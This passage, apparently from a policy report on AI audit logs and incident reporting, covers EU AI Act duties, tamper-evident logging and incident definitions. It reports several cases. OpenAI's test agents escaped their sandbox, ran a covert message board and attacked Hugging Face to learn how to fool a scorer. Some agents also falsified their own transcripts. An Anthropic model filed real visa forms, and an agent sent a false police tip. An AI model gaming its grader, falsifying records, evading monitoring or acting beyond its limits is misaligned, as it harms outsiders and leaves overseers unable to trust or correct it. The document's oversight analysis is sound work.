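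CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks for equipment such as cooling towers. Fink and colleagues describe a workflow in which a safety engineer identifies what must not happen, a control engineer turns this into a precise limit, and a specialist in formal methods writes it in a form a verifier can use. The three use different technical languages, so they commonly misunderstand each other and often have to repeat the process several times. An assurance case should therefore include the original safety requirement next to the formal property, so that a certifier can compare them.

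### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a broader set of documentation rules to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment or credit scoring. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

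Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents. On performance and testing, these include:

- the validation and testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the data;
- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate;
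- test logs and all test reports, with dates and the signatures of those responsible;
- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used;
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk.

None of these provisions requires a formal proof. A provider can include one as evidence of robustness, but can also comply with tests alone. The Act does not set a numerical failure rate or a minimum number of tests, so much depends on what "appropriate" means for each use. Requiring all test reports could help prevent providers from showing only their successes, though the text does not specify whether the requirement covers versions they abandoned.

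Most providers of high-risk systems for the uses listed in the Act assess their own compliance, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, had postponed the start of the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

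The Act leaves detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation law, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The maker of the runway detector would therefore deal with EASA's version of the high-risk requirements. Providers of general-purpose models have their own documentation duties under another part of the Act.

### The new role of outside auditors

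The most capable general-purpose models have no counterpart to EASA, with its decades of experience in certifying products. Governments have started to rely on private auditors to fill part of this gap. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) briefly describes two new California laws on the subject. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

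In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. These proposals are not yet law.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to negotiate their work before they know what standards to check against.

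Access largely determines how much an auditor's opinion is worth. EASA (2026) suggests that aviation authorities ask what documentation, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts they can review themselves. For an AI model, an auditor should be able to:

- confirm that the version under audit is the one that customers use;
- see every test run, including the failures and the runs on abandoned versions;
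- run new tests on cases that the developer has not seen;
- examine the weights and internal activity, particularly if the model may recognise tests;
- inspect the original logs and incident records, along with figures for how much people used the system;
- interview staff without their managers present;
- learn of material changes in time to review them.

Developers have reasonable concerns about giving outsiders this much access, because stolen weights would let someone else run the model and test results may describe dangerous capabilities. An auditor can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and leaving the weights there. This protects confidential material without limiting the examination, whereas a summary written by the developer does not let the auditor check anything.

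An auditor with full access may still hesitate to criticise the company that pays it. A regulator would have more reason to trust the result if it chose or approved the auditor, if the fee did not depend on the findings, and if the developer could not end the contract over an unwelcome conclusion. The auditor should not sell the same developer other services or check its own earlier work. It should send its full report directly to the regulator, even if the published version omits trade secrets.

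An assurance case gives the auditor a structure for its opinion. For example, a developer may claim that its coding agent will not damage systems outside its workspace. A proof may cover the program that blocks forbidden network connections, while tests measure how often the agent misuses the connections that the program allows. Logs from real use may reveal routes to outside systems that neither the proof nor the tests covered. The auditor can accept the proof, find the tests too narrow, and still support a weaker claim about agents with no internet access. Its opinion should state the version and conditions it covers, the remaining defeaters (unresolved reasons to doubt the claim), and any evidence the developer refused to provide.

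## Logs that can serve as evidence

Logs are useful to an auditor only if they contain the right information, have been retained and have not been altered. This is especially important for agents, which can take thousands of steps unobserved.

### Logs, incident records and incident reports

Suppose a manager asks a company's AI purchasing agent to order 50 pumps, and it orders 5,000. The log is everything the company's systems recorded as it happened, including the orders that went well. The incident record is an investigator's reconstruction of this one event, based on the log and other sources such as the supplier's invoice and interviews with staff. The incident report is what the company sends to others, such as a regulator, and usually leaves out much of the incident record.

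The investigator has to decide which log entries matter, and whoever writes the report decides which findings to include. A regulator who doubts the report therefore needs a way to check it against the log. The simplest way is for the report to cite the log entries behind each statement, so that an auditor can look them up.

### What an agent's log must hold

Companies often log a great deal and still can't explain what an agent did. Darinor (2026), in *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It*, lists three questions that ordinary logs tend to leave open: what the model saw, why it picked a particular tool, and whose authority it acted under. To reconstruct the pump order, an investigator would need:

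- The version of the model, and of the software and settings around it. If the developer has since updated the model, tests on the new version may not explain the old one's mistake.
- The instructions, meaning all the text the model received at each step, including any documents or web pages it read. The manager may have mistyped the number, or an attacker may have hidden an instruction in the supplier's web page.
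- The tool calls, with the exact values sent and the replies. The agent may have asked for 50 pumps and run into a fault in the ordering software.
- The permissions in force at the time. If the agent had a limit of 100 pumps, a control failed, and if it had no limit, nobody had set one. CSC, the Isle of Man's cyber security centre, advises investigators to check whether permissions had become broader.
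- The outputs, including messages to people. An agent that ordered 5,000 pumps and told the manager it had ordered 50 is a bigger problem than one that reported the number correctly.
- The times, taken from synchronised clocks. An approval at 10:03 cannot have authorised an order at 10:02.
- The identity of the agent. A company may run hundreds of copies of the same model, and one agent can hand work to another, so each needs its own identifier and a link to whoever or whatever started it.
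- The identity of the operator, the person or company the agent was working for. This tells the investigator who could authorise the order and who has to answer for it.

The log must hold the outputs word for word because the investigator may not be able to reproduce them. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same agent with the same instructions might order 50 pumps the next time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Incident Response* (2026) discusses how this randomness disrupts the usual procedures for investigating computer incidents.

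*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions is not enough when people and AI systems share the work. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from people not providing the oversight they were supposed to. The pump log should therefore also record whether the agent asked anyone for approval, what that person saw on the screen and how long they took, since someone who approved a 40-page order after two seconds probably didn't read it.

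### Detecting later changes

A company that has ordered 4,950 unwanted pumps may be tempted to edit its log. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash function *H*, which turns any text into a number of fixed length called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i).

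A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Let each entry be a number of pumps, start with h₀ = 1, and let H(h, e) be the remainder after dividing 3h + e by 97. Now suppose that someone later changes the first entry to put the blame on the manager:

| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Altered value | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pumps the manager requested | 50 | 53 | 5,000 | 56 |
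| 2. Pumps the agent ordered | 5,000 | 18 | 5,000 | 27 |
| 3. Pumps the supplier confirmed | 5,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 37 |

Changing the first entry changes every hash after it. An auditor who had noted only the final hash, 10, would recompute the chain, get 37 and know that someone had altered the log.

The toy function is too weak for real use, because changing the 50 to 147 would leave every hash unchanged. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷.

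Anyone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recompute all the hashes. The new chain of 56, 27 and 37 is consistent. They could also cut off the last entry, leaving a valid chain that ends in 18. The company therefore has to regularly send its latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or a regulator. If it does this every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries. A SHA-256 hash takes only 32 bytes and doesn't reveal the contents of the log.

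None of this helps if an entry was false when the software wrote it. If the log had recorded from the start that the manager requested 5,000 pumps, the hashes would have been 56, 27 and 37, and the auditor would find nothing wrong. The auditor would also find nothing wrong if the software had never recorded the agent's order, because the other two entries would form a valid chain with the hashes 53 and 18.

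### Records that the agent cannot write

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An outside review of the incident found that some of the agents' own records were false (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Investigators should therefore rely, where possible, on records that the agent cannot write to.

One such source is the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Darinor points out that the harness handles everything the model reads before the model sees it, and every tool call before it takes effect. The harness can copy all of this to storage that the agent can't rewrite. The agent should not hold the password to that storage or run on the same machine.

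The harness records only what passes through it. If an agent finds another route to the internet, the harness will not record the connection, but a separate log at the network's exit point may. Records held by other organisations are better still, because neither the agent nor its operator controls them. In the pump example, the supplier's copy of the order would show how many pumps the agent ordered. An investigator can also compare two independent records and examine any events on which they disagree.

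Formal verification could make the harness more trustworthy. A developer could try to prove that

for every tool call c that the harness carries out, the log already holds an entry for c.

Such a proof would rule out missing entries for calls made through the harness, though not for actions by other routes.

A log can record perfectly what a model wrote and still contain false statements. If the agent wrote "I have ordered 50 pumps", the log proves only that it wrote the sentence, and the investigator still has to compare that sentence with the tool call.

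### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act says that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. It applies from December 2027 or August 2028, like the other duties for high-risk systems. Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes that the logs have to serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
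- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the logs must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A provider could reasonably conclude that a recruitment system needs to log nearly everything in the pump list, but the article does not mention model versions, instructions or tool calls.

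Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months could be too short in recruitment, where a pattern of discrimination may take years to show up. Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 requires tamper-evident storage.

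Six months is still much longer than some companies keep records by default. According to Darinor, OpenAI's standard retention period for business customers who connect to its models directly is 30 days, or zero under contracts that forbid retention. The National Law Review warns that some AI tools delete prompts and outputs quickly, or overwrite them as the user works. In the Hugging Face case, the activity that led up to the attack began in May, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the attackers until 20 July. By then, a 30-day limit would have deleted the logs of the earliest activity. A deployer that relies on another company's model should therefore keep its own copy of everything it sends and receives.

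The Act's logging duties also leave out many agents because they cover only high-risk systems. General coding agents and models that developers are testing internally usually don't fall into that category.

### Standards for AI logs

Two standards are meant to fill in the details that the Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, along with an information model (a common structure for the entries). EN 18229-1, a European standard, covers logging among other topics and refers to the international one. Neither was finished in June, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment.

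The drafters intend EN 18229-1 to become a "harmonised" standard. Authorities would then presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users or surroundings. The draft also covers what providers should tell deployers about logging in the instructions for use.

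Both standards tie logging to risk management. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as designed for use with a risk management system, and the European draft includes risk management activities to identify which events to log. This keeps logs to a manageable size. But a company may not log events related to a risk it failed to foresee, and those are often the events an investigator most needs. For agents, it would be safer to record every tool call by default and require a reason for leaving any out.

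### The US guidance of October 2026

The US government has addressed agents more directly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and "super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.)

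The fifth practice is "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". The agencies place it in the "respond" stage, after an organisation has detected an incident, but there will be little to collect unless the organisation has already set up its logs. Several of the other practices help with this:

- Agents' network traffic should go through a monitored gateway, which creates a record outside the agent.
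- Organisations should validate and secure their monitors. The agencies expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and a log store is one more system that may have them.
- Organisations should map the channels that agents could use to communicate without permission, which shows where a log might have gaps.
- Outsiders should have a way to report incidents and send information, so that investigators can compare their records with the company's.

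The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that an agent cannot leave anything behind for a later agent to find. But wiping a machine after each run also deletes any logs stored on it, which could destroy evidence, so the harness has to send its log entries elsewhere during the run.

The guidance is a first version, and companies don't have to follow it. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring and evidence collection among the subjects for further work.

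### What detailed logs cost

Text takes up little storage space, but screenshots take up far more. An agent that reads and writes a million tokens a day produces about 4 megabytes of text, so 10,000 such agents produce about 40 gigabytes a day. If each agent works from a 1-megabyte screenshot taken every five seconds, the same 10,000 agents produce about 170 terabytes a day.

Reading the logs is a bigger problem than storing them. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Chris Painter, president of METR, one of the two organisations that reviewed the Hugging Face incident, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests because of the volume of data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI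 systems*). The federal guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. Keeping the original log at least lets people check a sample of what the monitors passed, and search the rest once they know what to look for. Similarly, Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, says CISA's August advice on logging for federal agencies comes down to whether an organisation can use its logs when an attack comes.

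Logs also contain whatever users typed or uploaded, which may include medical details or confidential contracts. Brooks Kushman (2026), a law firm, warns that keeping prompts and outputs gives attackers a larger and more valuable target. Privacy law may require a company to delete a user's messages, but deleting an entry would break a simple hash chain. The company can avoid this by keeping each message outside the chain, together with a random number r_i, and putting only their hash into the chain:

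h_i = H(h_(i−1), H(r_i, message_i)).

The company can later delete the message and the random number, and the chain will still pass the check. The random number stops anyone from recovering a short message by guessing it and comparing hashes. Investigators cannot read a deleted message, so a company that discovers an incident should immediately suspend automatic deletion of anything related to it.

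Logs may also expose trade secrets. An agent's log may reveal how its developer designed the tools and instructions, and a rival could train its own model on the reasoning. The developer can keep the log until there is an investigation if it gives the regulator hashes of the log at first. The regulator can then use the hashes to verify that nobody has changed the log. OpenAI gave the reviewers of the Hugging Face incident about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, so developers can share such material in confidence when they choose to.

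METR used that reasoning to work out why individual agents had joined the attack. Investigators may not always have such reasoning, because a model can do part of it internally without writing it out. A log of the text would then show what the agent did but not why.

Recording all of a model's internal activity would take a lot of storage. A model with 100 layers that produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer for each token would generate 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes for a million tokens, compared with 4 megabytes for the text itself. If the log holds the exact tokens, the developer can instead recompute the activity later by running them through the same weights, apart from small rounding differences. Researchers can interpret only some of this activity, but their methods may improve after the incident. Developers therefore have to keep a retired model's weights for as long as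 they keep its logs.

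## What counts as an incident

A log records everything an agent does, but most of it doesn't interest a regulator, so someone has to decide which events are serious enough to report. Governments define these events very differently, and one that is urgent under one document can fall entirely outside another's definition.

### The definitions compared

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published the broadest definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

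- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. The OECD's terms help governments and researchers classify events consistently, but they do not require anyone to report them.

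The EU's AI Act sets a higher bar. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" in the running of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
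- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents. Article 55 places the same duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The Commission has drafted guidance for high-risk systems that would fill some of the gaps. According to A&O Shearman, the draft would count a breach of fundamental rights only if it was significant and on a large scale. For damage to property, Taylor Wessing (2025) lists the importance of the property and the permanence of the damage among the factors. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning as one purpose of the reports, but the Act's definition mostly covers events that have already done harm.

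California, New York and Illinois use identical wording for a "critical safety incident" in their laws on frontier AI. It has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
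- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

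In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define two terms for agents. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

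| Term | Harm required | Systems covered | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Any harm on the list | Any AI system | Development and use |
| OECD hazard | None, if harm was plausible | Any AI system | Development and use |
| EU serious incident | Serious harm, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | For the duty to report, high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models | Use; lawyers dispute whether it covers tests before release |
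| States' critical safety incident | Death, injury or mass damage, except in the deception category | Frontier models | Any, except deception that a test was designed to elicit |
| US control incident | None | Agents | Development, testing and use |
| US control near miss | None | Agents | Development, testing and use |

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

NIST already had a definition of a cybersecurity incident. It covers events that unlawfully endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a computer system, as well as violations of security rules or acceptable-use policies. The October guidance explains that an AI system is the *source* of a control incident, while a computer system or its data is the *target* of a cybersecurity incident. An event can be one, the other or both:

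- A criminal who steals a hospital's records with ordinary software causes only a cybersecurity incident.
- An agent that moves a robot arm in a way its operator had forbidden causes only a control incident.
- An agent that breaks into another company's server on its own initiative causes both.

The agencies do not consider an agent "uninstructed" if an attacker directed it, for example through prompt injection. If a purchasing agent orders 5,000 pumps because an attacker hid that instruction in a supplier's web page, the order is not primarily a control incident. Investigators cannot classify the event without knowing what the agent read, which is another reason to log it.

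### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known test of these definitions is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of these runs, the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. They did both, mostly by misusing an internal server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message an agent left for other agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May.

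One internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took the server down. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, but the people leading the response did not realise that agents had been using the server as a message board.

OpenAI then resumed its tests of hacking ability. In one of them, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. By 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks had set up a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that peaked between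 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

The public learned of this in stages. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but did not know whose it was. According to Forlini, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and on 21 July it informed Hugging Face and the public. In that statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had been looking for the test's solutions. A week later it added that the models had also entered four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face published its analysis on 29 July, and OpenAI staff described the message board at a security conference on 5 August.

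OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI's report corrected the earlier account of the motive. The agents could already generate the hidden strings, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating.

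The outside investigation was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, rather than the two days originally planned. OpenAI restricted them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the message board in May and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or planned to fix the problems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes it.

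METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. The findings on the agents' behaviour are detailed and rest on more than a thousand transcripts, but they are little help in judging OpenAI's own conduct.

### Applying the definitions to the attack

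The attack is an incident under the OECD's definition because a break-in that forces a company to repair its servers harms property. The agents' earlier internet access caused no reported harm to anyone outside OpenAI, but it could plausibly have led to harm, so it is a hazard.

It is also a control incident. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, their actions were significant, and they broke out of both the sandbox and the scope of their task. Since the definition covers "one or more" agents, it makes more sense to treat the whole group as having acted without instructions than to count some agents as "instructed" because others gave them orders. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The agent that posted "GO" was not the operator, and the agencies' examples of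 an adversarial source are attacks through prompts and backdoors.

The definition fits well, as expected, because the agencies wrote it three months after the attack. It would also cover the internet access on 26 May, which is more informative because that access came more than six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Definitions that depend on harm could not have drawn attention to the problem that early.

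The state laws are harder to apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, which they wrote for the Institute for Law & AI in July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) rule out three of the four categories at once because nobody was hurt and the damage was far too small. That leaves deception, which they split into three elements:

- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but uncertain. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks, and nobody had yet said publicly whether they tried to hide it.
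- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** They considered this arguably met. The test was meant to bring out hacking skills within a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They expected this to be the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's capabilities raise the risk somewhat, and this attack was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

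The August reports make the case on deception much stronger. METR found that agents had studied how to edit or delete the transcripts of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified commands, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but developers also use transcripts to monitor agents, so this could well count as subverting the developer's monitoring. The dispute would then be about catastrophic risk. California's law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as conduct that can create such a risk, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But a small attack is weak evidence that a model could cause a billion dollars in damage.

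California decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He said this 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but the deception category concerns what a model does to its own developer, with or without a cyberattack.

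Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes the duty to report depend on information that the report is supposed to produce. A developer may be unable to tell whether its model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, until someone has investigated.

The attack killed nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, two of the harms covered by the EU's definition of a serious incident. The agents did obtain private data, which may have breached data protection law if any of it was personal, although the draft guidance would require a large-scale breach. They also damaged the security of Hugging Face's servers, but a company can rebuild servers. The case for calling the attack a serious incident is therefore arguable but not obvious on the wording of Article 3(49) alone. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, strengthens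 the case because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model.

In their Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. For another event, the "RubyGems" incident, however, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

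### The dispute over the research exemption

A serious incident is reportable only if the Act applies to the activity that caused it. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test, and an unreleased research model caused most of the damage.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. He adds that the duty in Article 55 applies only to providers of models already on the market. Developers run their most demanding tests before release, so he regards the gap as structural. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

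The simplest reply is that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and an exemption for testing before release is hard to apply to new tests of such a product. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that Sol is available in Europe and that its provider has duties under the Act. Sol has a smaller role in OpenAI's report than the research model, but its agents did reproduce one of the attacks and copy private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

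Another reply concerns models that stay inside the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't apply to them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo for Apollo Research, had set out the arguments on both sides seven months before the attack. Apollo Research reads the exemption as ending with the first deployment, whether internal or external. The Act would then cover a model that a company's own engineers use to write code, even if customers never get access to it.

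That reading may not cover OpenAI's research model, which was still undergoing tests. Apollo also concedes that the Act's treatment of general-purpose models is uncertain, because one part refers to placing them "on the market" without mentioning internal use. Pistillo discusses a further exemption, in Article 2(6), for scientific research and development, which a company might invoke for a model it built purely for research.

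Lawyers also disagree about how to treat a test that escapes containment. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that leaves a supposedly sealed environment and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as something a provider does outside the laboratory to gather data, which suggests a planned trial, and OpenAI did not plan one. Still, real-world tests are excluded because they can hurt outsiders, and this test did. It would be strange if a company had more duties for a careful public trial than for a laboratory test it failed to contain.

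GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement probably brought the July attack within the Act, and the same attack by the research model alone might have fallen outside it. If so, whether the public authorities hear about an attack could depend on which models a company happened to include in a test.

The Commission has not settled what counts as an incident, but its AI Office has requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Anthropic case concerned a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and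 what the companies had changed in response. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could begin that month.

### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

Most unintended actions by agents are much less dramatic than the attack on Hugging Face. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. During a test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

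This is a control incident if 20 false applications are "significant". The definition covers implicit limits, and the instruction to complete a practice form implied that the model should not send anything to the government. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised communication with outsiders. It is less clear whether this is also a cybersecurity incident. Nobody broke into anything, but NIST's definition includes violations of acceptable-use policies, and a government website's policy probably forbids fictitious applications.

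The other definitions exclude it. There was no death, injury or serious damage, and the model does not appear to have deceived its developer, so it is neither a serious incident in the EU nor a critical safety incident in California. Under the OECD's terms it is at most a hazard, for instance because a flood of false applications could delay real ones.

Anthropic also disclosed a case in which the police received a false tip. If an agent sent it without instructions, this too is an unauthorised communication with an outsider and so a control incident, whatever the police did next. Under the definitions that depend on harm, whether the tip counts depends on how the police respond. A tip that an officer reads and discards would not count. If the same tip led armed officers to the wrong house and someone died, it would be a serious incident in the EU, and under the state laws the question would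 be whether the developer had lost control of a frontier model. The agent's behaviour and the weakness that allowed it would be the same in both cases, so a regulator who waits for harm loses information about weaknesses in agents.

### Occurrence, detection and notification

Each incident has three dates: when it occurred, when someone detected it, and when they notified others. Reporting laws set deadlines that usually run from detection, so a company can meet its deadline and still report an event months after it happened. For OpenAI, the dates also depend on which event counts as the incident:

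| Event | Occurrence | Detection by OpenAI | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended internet access | 26 May | Late May, by one team | 5 August |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |

OpenAI disclosed the attack ten days after it occurred and within a day of tracing it to its own agents. If the incident is instead the earlier internet access, disclosure took 71 days, and one of OpenAI's teams had known about the access for nearly all of that time.

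The date of detection is the hardest for an outsider to establish. Taylor Wessing explains that under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the reporting period starts when the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has found a causal link to its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. One team at OpenAI saw the signs in May without understanding them, and the security staff who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. A company might argue that it was not "aware" until somebody connected such facts, which would reward slow investigation and poor internal communication. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded OpenAI's own investigation from its scope, so no independent report has examined what the company knew and when. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that this remains an open question.

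Hugging Face could tell at once that it had suffered a cybersecurity incident, because that depends only on what happened to its systems. But nobody could identify the attack as a control incident until OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* warns that when another company holds the facts needed to classify an event, the victim may have to notify others before it knows who was responsible.

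At least four months passed between the first visa applications, in May, and the public disclosure in October. The model repeated the mistake in August. If someone had detected and understood the applications in May, Anthropic could have blocked the website before the later applications.

### A trial of escalation criteria on ten incidents

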